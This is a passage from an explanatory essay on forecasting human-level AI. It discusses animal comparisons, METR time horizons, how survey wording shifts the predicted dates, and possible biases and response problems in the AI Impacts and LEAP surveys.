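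This suggests that a task's difficulty for people is a bad guide to its difficulty for machines. In 1995 a van called Navlab V steered itself for more than 95% of a drive across the United States, using a laptop with 25 MIPS. That much computing power is a little above an insect's on Moravec's ladder, although no insect could have done the task. Engineers have spent about thirty more years on the remaining 5% and haven't quite finished.

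The evolutionary explanation is probably incomplete. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs about ten years before they could write a decent essay, even though seeing is an ancient skill and writing essays a very recent one. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun gives another reason why language has been easier for computers than the physical world. A language has a limited number of words, so a computer can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, because the details of leaves, faces and shadows can vary in too many ways.

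Kaku's article shows how misleading a single ladder of intelligence can be. He thought computers lacked the common sense of a child, because they didn't know that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children. Mathematicians believed that a robot would need several hundred million such facts, and he said this problem had stalled AI for 20 years. Language models have since learned these facts from text, passing the child on that measure while robots still struggled with skills that Kaku placed near the bottom of the ladder.

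### How a single insect can give several dates

Even for one insect, the date when machines match it depends on what a researcher compares. If the comparison is computing power, machines matched insects in the early 1990s, when research robots passed 10 MIPS, Moravec's estimate for an insect.

A researcher could instead count the connections in the insect's brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. If a computer updates each connection 100 times a second, it has to do

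50,000,000 × 100 = 5 billion operations per second, or about 5,000 MIPS.

That is 500 times Moravec's figure for an insect, and the same as his 1999 figure for a lizard. Home computers passed this level before 2008, but nobody could have used one to copy a fly's brain, because the map of its connections didn't exist yet. Even the map isn't enough, because it shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how strongly they affect one another or how the brain changes when the fly is hungry. A cockroach has roughly a million neurons, so copying its brain would take even more work.

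Someone who cares only about behaviour can ignore the brain, but then has to choose which behaviour to compare. Moravec pointed out that ants follow scent trails and get lost when the trail is broken, and that factory robots had a similar problem when somebody moved one of the markers they steered by. So by the late 1980s robots were about as good as ants at following a trail, but much worse at most other things ants do.

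### LeCun's cat

LeCun has done more than anyone else to popularise the animal comparison. In May 2024, while LeCun was still at Meta, a researcher leaving OpenAI warned that people urgently needed to learn to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* lists what he thinks a cat has and AI lacks: an understanding of how physical things behave, a memory that lasts, and some ability to reason and plan.

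Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* describes LeCun making the same case at a summit in Paris in early 2025. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* reports that in April 2026 he called AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. He has no doubt, though, that machines will eventually match people in every field.

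LeCun thinks the missing part is a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the AI takes a certain action. An AI with a good one could compare many plans before acting and choose the one with the best predicted result, much as a cat judges a jump before making it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build world models, so he has a financial interest in being right.

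There has been some progress. Meta researchers trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it could then control robot arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and plan how to pick up and put down objects. This is impressive for so little robot training, but it falls short of what a cat can do, which includes hunting, climbing and landing safely after a fall.

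If LeCun is right, a date for cat-level AI would be very informative about when human-level AI will arrive. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview with him, summarises his view that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, not a human. Most of the difficulty would then come before dog-level AI, and human-level AI might follow soon after. Moravec estimated that a mouse has a thousandth of a human's computing power, a gap of ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years at the pace he assumed. Two researchers could agree on when AI will match an animal and still disagree by decades on when it will match people.

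It also matters which human abilities depend on the animal ones, as physical work clearly does. HLMI requires machines that can wire a house or lift a frail patient out of bed. Brooks says that nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can help an elderly person with even one of getting out of bed, washing or using the toilet. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the robot hands in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, HLMI can't arrive before then. But the LEAP panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so AGI could still arrive in 2030 even if Brooks is right about hands.

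LeCun also believes that all planning depends on a world model, including planning for desk work, and he says most AI agents can't predict the results of what they do. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because agents now complete day-long programming jobs, which they could not do without some ability to plan. But a programming agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, whereas a surgeon or the manager of a chemical plant often gets only one attempt. LeCun may be right about that kind of work, even though he seems to have been wrong about programming.

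Mathematics seems to need the animal abilities least. Babies learn at about eight to ten months that unsupported objects fall, long before they learn algebra, but machines may not have to learn in that order. An AI also doesn't need a cat's skills to be dangerous, because one that can break into computer systems could do a great deal of harm without a body.

### A test for cockroach-level AI

Survey designers could rescue the cockroach question by turning it into a test. Suppose they put a robot into ten cluttered kitchens it has never seen, and leave it in each for a week. Priya, an invented roboticist, gives the year by which she thinks a robot is as likely as not to meet each requirement:

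| Ability | Requirement | Priya's 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Starts to flee within a tenth of a second when someone swings a foam paddle at it | 2026 |
| Unfamiliar rooms | Reaches every part of the floor without getting stuck | 2029 |
| Recovery from damage | Keeps at least half its speed after losing a leg or wheel | 2030 |
| Foraging | Finds enough hidden batteries to keep running | 2032 |
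| Energy limit | Does all this on a hundredth of a watt | 2060 |

A robot passes only when it meets every requirement, so Priya's median year for the whole test can't be earlier than 2060. If the designers drop the energy limit, her median could be as early as 2032. The limit accounts for most of her wait, though the designers might think of it as a minor technical detail. There are good arguments for keeping it and for dropping it. A real cockroach uses only a few thousandths of a watt at rest, while a robot vacuum cleaner uses thousands of times as much, so a robot that passes without the limit hasn't really matched the insect. But a sceptic who wants to know whether machines are becoming intelligent probably doesn't care how much electricity they use.

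The length of the test matters almost as much. A robot that gets stuck at random about once a month has a 79% chance of getting through one week without trouble, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through six months. Moravec found that customers insisted on six months, and sent back robots that fell down the stairs after working perfectly for a month.

The designers also have to decide whether people may help the robot. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request to a person at the company to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests came in at once that the answers were slow, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. If a robot in the kitchen can send its camera pictures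 to a person whenever it cannot work out what to do, the test partly measures the person's ability.

Finally, the designers need a fair pass mark. A real cockroach sometimes walks into a trap or gets stepped on, so a robot shouldn't have to be perfect. They could put cockroaches in the same kitchens and require the robot to do as well as the average cockroach. They should also say whether engineers may train the robot on thousands of similar kitchens, and whether it must be as small as a cockroach, since a large robot can climb over a shoe but can't hide under a fridge.

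A test like this would make a good forecasting question. Robotics researchers know the subject, and most of them would live to see the result, which would show which of them forecast well. The question would be much less useful for predicting when AI will do the work of lawyers, programmers or mathematicians, because those jobs don't require the physical skills being tested.

### Time horizons as a ladder

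METR's time horizon is a scale based on human tasks instead of animals. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

The calculation can be written roughly as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

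where p(t) is the AI's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of only 6.75 hours, so any quoted horizon needs its success rate.

The best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Unlike Kaku's monkey, these horizons are measured, and forecasters can find out within months whether they were right.

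The measurements are still rough. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The harder tasks added since should help.

A more serious problem is that most of the tasks are software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the results as if they showed AI was about to replace office workers in general. METR has begun to test work that depends more on judgement, and the results are weaker. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than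 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work in companies may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the 80% time horizon based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months, the time five doublings take at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if it is, progress on the benchmark is becoming a less reliable guide to progress at work.

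No one knows how many steps remain before human-level AI, either. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show that one AI is better than another, but not how much better. Time horizons have a natural unit, but going from 20 hours to 40 may be a bigger or smaller gain in ability than going from one hour to two.

Moravec's paradox also applies to this ladder. Clearing a cluttered kitchen table takes a person about five minutes, so it would sit hundreds of times lower on a scale of human time than a 27-hour programming job, but it is probably harder for a machine. Time horizons can rank programming tasks fairly well, but HLMI includes clearing tables, so a forecaster who wants a date for it also needs evidence about robots.

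## How the wording of the question changes the date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median year was 2047 for tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for occupations (FAOL), even though both would require machines to clear tables and wire houses as well as write programs.

AI Impacts chose at random who would answer which question, so the two groups presumably held much the same opinions before they started reading. The gap isn't a fluke of one survey either, because Grace and colleagues report a large one every time:

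| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Tasks and occupations

In the survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", which means that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

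A surgeon's job consists of examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and talking to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would be left of the job. HLMI should therefore bring FAOL with it:

P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t).

Full automation of labour (FAOL) could come earlier than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since some tasks aren't part of anybody's job. It shouldn't come later, because jobs are made up of tasks. Deciding which task to do next, as a surgeon has to, is also a task.

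One possible explanation is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone in the FAOL group who feared a world war could reasonably give a later date. But the fear would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the combined forecasts, and by 2110 they give HLMI an 80% chance and FAOL a 50% chance. If D is the chance of a disruption that prevents full automation until then,

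(1 − D) × 80% = 50%,

so D is about 38%. Around 2050, the forecasts are roughly 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, which makes D 60%. The typical researcher would have to think that something will probably derail science within about thirty years. Some may be that gloomy, but it is hard to believe that most are.

The questions that came before FAOL probably matter more. AI Impacts first asked the FAOL group when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to predict when that would happen, before finally asking about all occupations. The HLMI group could answer from a general impression of how fast AI was improving, while the FAOL group had just been thinking about a job they considered especially hard to automate.

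If that explains the gap, a sceptic has a good argument for preferring 2116. Full automation can't happen until the last job is automated, so people who have thought about that job should give better answers. But those people may have chosen the wrong job. When Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs people named, the largest group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Many respondents apparently thought work like their own would be among the last to be automated. Given what AI agents can now do in programming, some of those choices already look doubtful.

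The two groups may also have imagined different events, in which case 2047 and 2116 could both be sensible answers. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought some people might include physical work when they read about occupations but not tasks. Others might have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to think only about feasibility.

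The survey can't show which explanation is right, because AI Impacts changed the noun, the condition about science and the preceding questions all at once. Separating their effects would take eight versions of the question, one for each combination. Even one extra version, asking about occupations without first asking about particular jobs, would show how much those earlier questions affect the answer.

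Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give both dates. Of the 20 that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends treating the questions as two wordings of one question and combining the answers, which gives a median of 2073 with his preferred statistics. This would stop people from picking the date they like. But if the FAOL group was thinking about adoption and the HLMI group about feasibility, 2073 is a compromise between the dates of two different events.

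### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

AI Impacts also compared two formats, and this comparison is much cleaner because the event stayed the same. It asked half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities, with questions along these lines:

- **Fixed probabilities:** In how many years will there be a 50% chance that HLMI is feasible? (The other probabilities were 10% and 90%.)
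- **Fixed years:** How likely is it that HLMI will be feasible within 20 years? (The other periods were 10 and 40 years.)

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published 2047 combines the two. The wording shouldn't matter to someone with a settled opinion. Ruth, the invented respondent whose median year is 2056, would name 2056 if asked for the year with a 50% chance, and would say 50% if asked for the chance by 2056.

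These figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, but the difference is just as clear in the median answers that people typed in, which Adamczewski lists:

| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
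| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The wording also affected estimates for narrower milestones. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other people for the year by which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

It isn't clear why people give later dates when they are asked for probabilities rather than years. Perhaps someone asked for the year with a 10% chance starts with a date quite soon and works outwards, while someone asked for the chance within the next ten years starts near zero and works up slowly.

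Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Researchers could test this by checking each format's forecasts against milestones that AI has since reached. Asking for years would probably score better at the moment, simply because it produces earlier dates and recent progress has been fast. A fair test would also need to cover periods of slow progress.

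### Extinction and example odds

Wording also changes what people say about danger. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so the mistake seems stable. Mentioning a loss of control may make it easier to imagine how extinction would happen.

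Some changes in wording make little difference. AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, and for half of them it added work on bias to the examples of such research. The two groups gave almost the same answers.

The largest known effect of wording comes from a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. The institute then showed the same people examples of known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

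The institute changed both the examples and the way people wrote their answers, so either could be responsible. Ezra Karger, its research director, discusses the result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. People can also use very different numbers to express the same feeling that something is unlikely. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about the risk of extinction and put it at about 15%.

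A sceptic could argue that researchers' 5% would also fall sharply if they saw the odds of being struck by lightning. This is possible, since nobody had tested it on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. But Grace and colleagues expect researchers' expertise and mathematical training to protect them somewhat from this effect. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which suggests that further thought would not usually make the figure tiny.

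There is even less reason to expect such a collapse in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Many people have little sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, but median years depend on probabilities around 50%, which are much more familiar. A fall from 2% to almost nothing is also only about two percentage points. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two points a year, so a two-point change near the middle of the forecast would move the median by roughly one year. The same change would matter much more to someone estimating the chance of human-level AI arriving next year.

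### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Even when a question has only one version, people can misunderstand the answers. In the first wave of LEAP, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

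The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes is not a probability. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out in November 2025, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning the election.

The difference can be large, as a calculation by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Here is a similar one. Hana, an invented panellist, gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction for the share of votes is

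0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

If she had predicted 23% on the same assumptions, she would have been giving rapid progress only about a 5% chance. The two numbers match only if she expects the whole panel to judge correctly.

It is also unclear which question the experts were answering. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question. If most of the experts made the same mistake, 23% may be close to the probability they gave to rapid progress after all, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

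By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, which would make a direct forecast of "rapid progress" impossible to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger added that the panel's verdict was more trustworthy than that of one stubborn member who would call progress rapid whatever happened. But titotal replied that someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might just think the panellists will choose at random. The simplest remedy is to also ask for the probability of rapid progress, even though nobody can score the answer.

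*A major flaw* originally raised a different objection, that respondents could choose between only three scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no scenario in which AI hardly improved. Calling so much progress "slow" might lead people to expect more than they otherwise would, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

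A LEAP report author replied that panellists only had to pick the closest scenario, so anyone who expected AI to stagnate could choose the slow one. Adding scenarios would also have lengthened an already long question, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The slow scenario looks less ambitious now than it did in 2025. Judging by METR's time horizons, AI has probably met the programming requirement four years early, though freelance jobs may be messier than METR's tasks. The list of scenarios may still have affected the answers. The institute could test this by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves. If many more people in that half expected slow progress or none, the original list had been raising forecasts.

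### What the numbers are still good for

If small changes in wording can move the date by decades, a sceptic may reasonably ask whether the researchers have an opinion at all. Adamczewski concedes that "purists" might describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable". Grace and colleagues also take the effects of wording as evidence that the forecasts are not accurate.

Larger surveys don't solve this problem. Random differences between people mostly cancel out in a large sample, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of respondents. AI Impacts had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which roughly halves this error. But everyone who gets the same question reads the same words, so adding respondents doesn't reduce an error caused by the wording.

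The difference between the two formats is good evidence that researchers' opinions are unsettled, since only the form of the answer changed and the event was the same. The gap between tasks and occupations is weaker evidence, because people may have had firm opinions about two different events. In either case, this uncertainty adds to the doubt that respondents state in their answers. Ruth says that human-level AI could arrive in 2031 or 2120, and she might give a different range if the question were worded differently.

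The wording can't explain why both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same wording both times. The change for HLMI was statistically significant even among only the people who named years. Even the format that produced later dates gave an estimate of 34 years until HLMI in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

A sceptic who decides in advance what would change his mind should specify the question and its format as well as the year. With the earlier threshold of 2050, the 2023 survey would have met his condition when researchers named years (2040) but not when they named probabilities (2057). If he had meant FAOL, the estimate would have been far later than 2050.

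The wording matters less for some decisions than for others. In the earlier example, a government should start a safety programme now if human-level AI has more than a 4% chance of arriving within ten years. Researchers who answered in probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 18% within ten years, and FAOL 6%. Both averages are above 4%, although the median dates are almost 70 years apart. But the median ten-year answer for FAOL was zero, so a government that relied on that median would wait.

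## Whether fear, enthusiasm or money biases the estimates

A carefully worded survey is still unreliable if the people who answer it are biased. Many sceptics suspect bias because early dates for human-level AI tend to come from people who fear it, are enthusiastic about it or sell it.

This suspicion combines three claims that need different evidence. Fear may lead people to give earlier dates than they would if they were calmer. People who already expect AI to succeed soon may be more likely to become AI researchers. And researchers who expect it early may be more likely to answer surveys. The first is a motivated estimate, meaning one biased by what the person fears, hopes for or stands to gain. The other two are selection effects, which can distort an average even when everyone is honest.

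Other people have motives too, and several of these push dates later:

| Source of bias | Who is exposed to it | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Worried researchers and campaigners | Earlier if dread makes AI seem close, later if people avoid believing that something terrible will happen to them |
| Optimism before choosing a career | AI researchers, especially those working on AGI | Earlier |
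| Keenness to answer | Survey respondents | Earlier, if people with early dates are keener |
| Selling AI or raising money for it | Company heads and employees | Earlier |
| Avoiding regulation | The same companies | Later, because a distant danger seems to need no new laws |
| Defending a rival approach | Researchers who think current methods are a dead end | Later for current methods, perhaps earlier for their own |
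| Competing for attention and funds | Researchers who study the harms AI does now | Later |
| Protecting a reputation | University researchers | Later |

An AI company has reason to tell investors that human-level AI is near and to tell legislators that it is far away. LeCun's scepticism about language models helps his own company, but he also has to persuade investors that its world models will work before their money runs out. Almost everyone who gives a date has some motive, so asking how large each bias could be is more useful than just identifying motives.

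### An argument on LessWrong in 2010

Readers of LessWrong were already debating selection effects in 2010. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, had explained why he thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. A forum member who worked in pure mathematics took the date seriously but worried that people like Legg were a biased sample. The mathematician asked why nearly all mainstream scientists seemed unaware of it if there was a large chance of superhuman AI within 15 years, and put the chance that they had all missed something so striking at about 5%.

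Others replied that scientists rarely look outside their specialities and few would risk their reputations on an idea that sounded so odd. One thought scientists' behaviour revealed little about their beliefs, because hardly anyone changes their life over something 15 years away. Another asked whether anyone had polled these mainstream scientists. The mathematician had not, and was relying on conversations with computer scientists.

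A forum member familiar with the Singularity Institute's data said that many researchers who had lived through the collapse of the 1980s AI boom now gave later dates, and that many refused to predict at all for fear of raising expectations. Their silence would make published predictions too early on average if these researchers mostly expected late dates, and too late if they were hiding early dates to avoid hype.

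In 2010, one of Legg's defenders argued that he could not be a naive enthusiast, because he understood that advanced AI might be dangerous. The defender was treating fear of AI as evidence that a forecaster was unbiased, but sceptics now often treat it as evidence of bias. Both arguments can't be right in general, and people can use either one to dismiss the forecasters they already disagree with.

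### Do optimists become AI researchers?

AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that experts' dates are too early. It reasons that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to specialise in it. Their forecasts would then be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned just as much about AI.

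The Singularity Institute's collection of published predictions fits this account. In it, AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in the rest of AI, who expected it sooner than outsiders did. The samples are tiny, with 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers. In Müller and Bostrom's larger survey, people at AGI conferences expected human-level AI ten years sooner than highly cited AI authors did.

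But AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner partly because they are optimists and partly because they know more about the problem. AI Impacts accepts that it can't rule out expertise as the explanation, and treats the two-decade gap as a rough upper limit on how much more biased AGI researchers are than other AI researchers.

Kaj Sotala, who worked with Armstrong on the history of AI predictions, commented under *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* that people at AGI conferences were extremely self-selected. He thought Kruel's interviews were also unrepresentative, but somewhat better because Kruel had contacted mainstream researchers too.

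The people Baum and colleagues questioned at an AGI conference in 2009 probably had a financial motive as well, since researchers need grants. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that they gave a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion, because of a typing error in some copies), they moved their dates by only a few years. People seeking grants would have had a reason to say that money would make a big difference, so these answers suggest enthusiasm more than salesmanship.

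Predictions that people volunteer in public are probably more biased than survey answers. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that surveys are usually anonymous, which makes them unattractive to anyone who wants to be known for a particular view, and that a much larger share of people will answer a survey than will publish a prediction. 80,000 Hours recommends the AI Impacts surveys because they cover a broad group, which reduces the selection effects among people who work directly on AGI. The surveys can't remove the selection effects of who chooses to work on AI at all.

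### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

People who hope that superhuman AI will cure ageing and let them live forever might also persuade themselves that it will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007.

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each expected death, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance, so 12 is no sign of a strong pattern.

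This rules out a large bias towards the very end of life, but people who hope to see human-level AI could favour any date before their death. A better test is whether older people give earlier dates than younger people. The forum member who described the Singularity Institute's data said that young people did not systematically predict later dates. Grace and colleagues also found that time in the field had no significant effect on when researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI. That comparison included only 208 people, so it could have missed a difference of several years.

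### Who paid for the survey

The most prominent criticism of the AI Impacts survey concerns fear and the money behind it. In 2024 Scientific American reported that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism, the movement that also supports much of the work on AI catastrophe. The published paper lists two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

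Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about human extinction without saying how it would happen. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the effective altruism movement, said some researchers were unhappy that concern about extinction was crowding out other issues.

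Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that criticism of her group as effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". But she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts were more varied than people thought. She also thought that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about extinction.

These criticisms mostly concern the questions about danger. Dietterich is right that respondents had to assume HLMI would exist when they judged whether it would be good or bad. When asked for a date, however, they could type "never". Grace and colleagues kept those answers in the results and recorded them as 100 million years.

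AI Impacts also made choices that would be strange for a group trying to promote early dates. It registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymous answers, so critics can redo the calculations. It put the 2116 date for full automation in the paper's abstract, next to the 2047 date for HLMI. Funders may influence which questions a survey asks, but there is little sign that they influenced the dates.

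### Who answered it

Critics have a stronger case when they ask who replied. AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly wrote that this rate was too low to trust, since researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the survey. She noted that leading medical journals want response rates above 60% or 65%. Grace and colleagues reply that large surveys of experts usually get far lower rates. One review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, and suggested that about 10% was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

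A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply are like the people who don't, and AI Impacts tried several ways to make the two groups alike.

AI Impacts first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. For a survey that took about 16 minutes, that should attract some people who have no special interest in the future of AI. A larger payment might not have helped, because Grace says that when her team tried $100 the year before, it lowered the response rate if anything. The pilot could also have shown whether unpaid volunteers gave earlier dates than people who took part for the money, but AI Impacts later offered payment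 to the unpaid group too, so the two groups could no longer be compared in this way.

The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", which probably kept many people's views on extinction from affecting whether they replied. It did less to prevent bias from enthusiasm, because people excited by AI progress might have been more drawn to that subject than people who thought progress had stalled. The emails also named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys, so curious recipients could find out what to expect.

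Dietterich left after seeing the questions, but few others seem to have done so. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. Even if all 492 had answered and given HLMI no chance of arriving by 2047, the combined forecast for that year would have fallen only from 50% to about 42%. Most of the selection must therefore have happened earlier, when people decided whether to open the survey.

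To see who had ignored the invitation, Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't:

| Group | How common among those who replied |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among those who didn't reply |
| Women | 66% as common as among those who didn't reply |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted |
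| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted |

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that she expected such surveys to attract more junior people. She was right about who replied, but Grace and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' citations and their HLMI dates. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, and comparing people within the sample can't show what difference that made.

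The only clear link between researchers' backgrounds and their dates is that those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, which suggests that the published date is too late, though probably by less than a year.

### People who think about AI a great deal

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI, and only 10.3% said they had thought that much about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Both figures should have been higher if the survey had mainly attracted people obsessed with the future of AI.

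Did these people give earlier dates? The paper doesn't say. Its appendices compare HLMI dates by region, time in the field, citations and place of publication, but not by how much thought people had given to the subject. It is still possible to work out how much such a small group could matter. Suppose that all of the 7.6% were certain HLMI would arrive by 2047. Without them, the combined chance for that year would be

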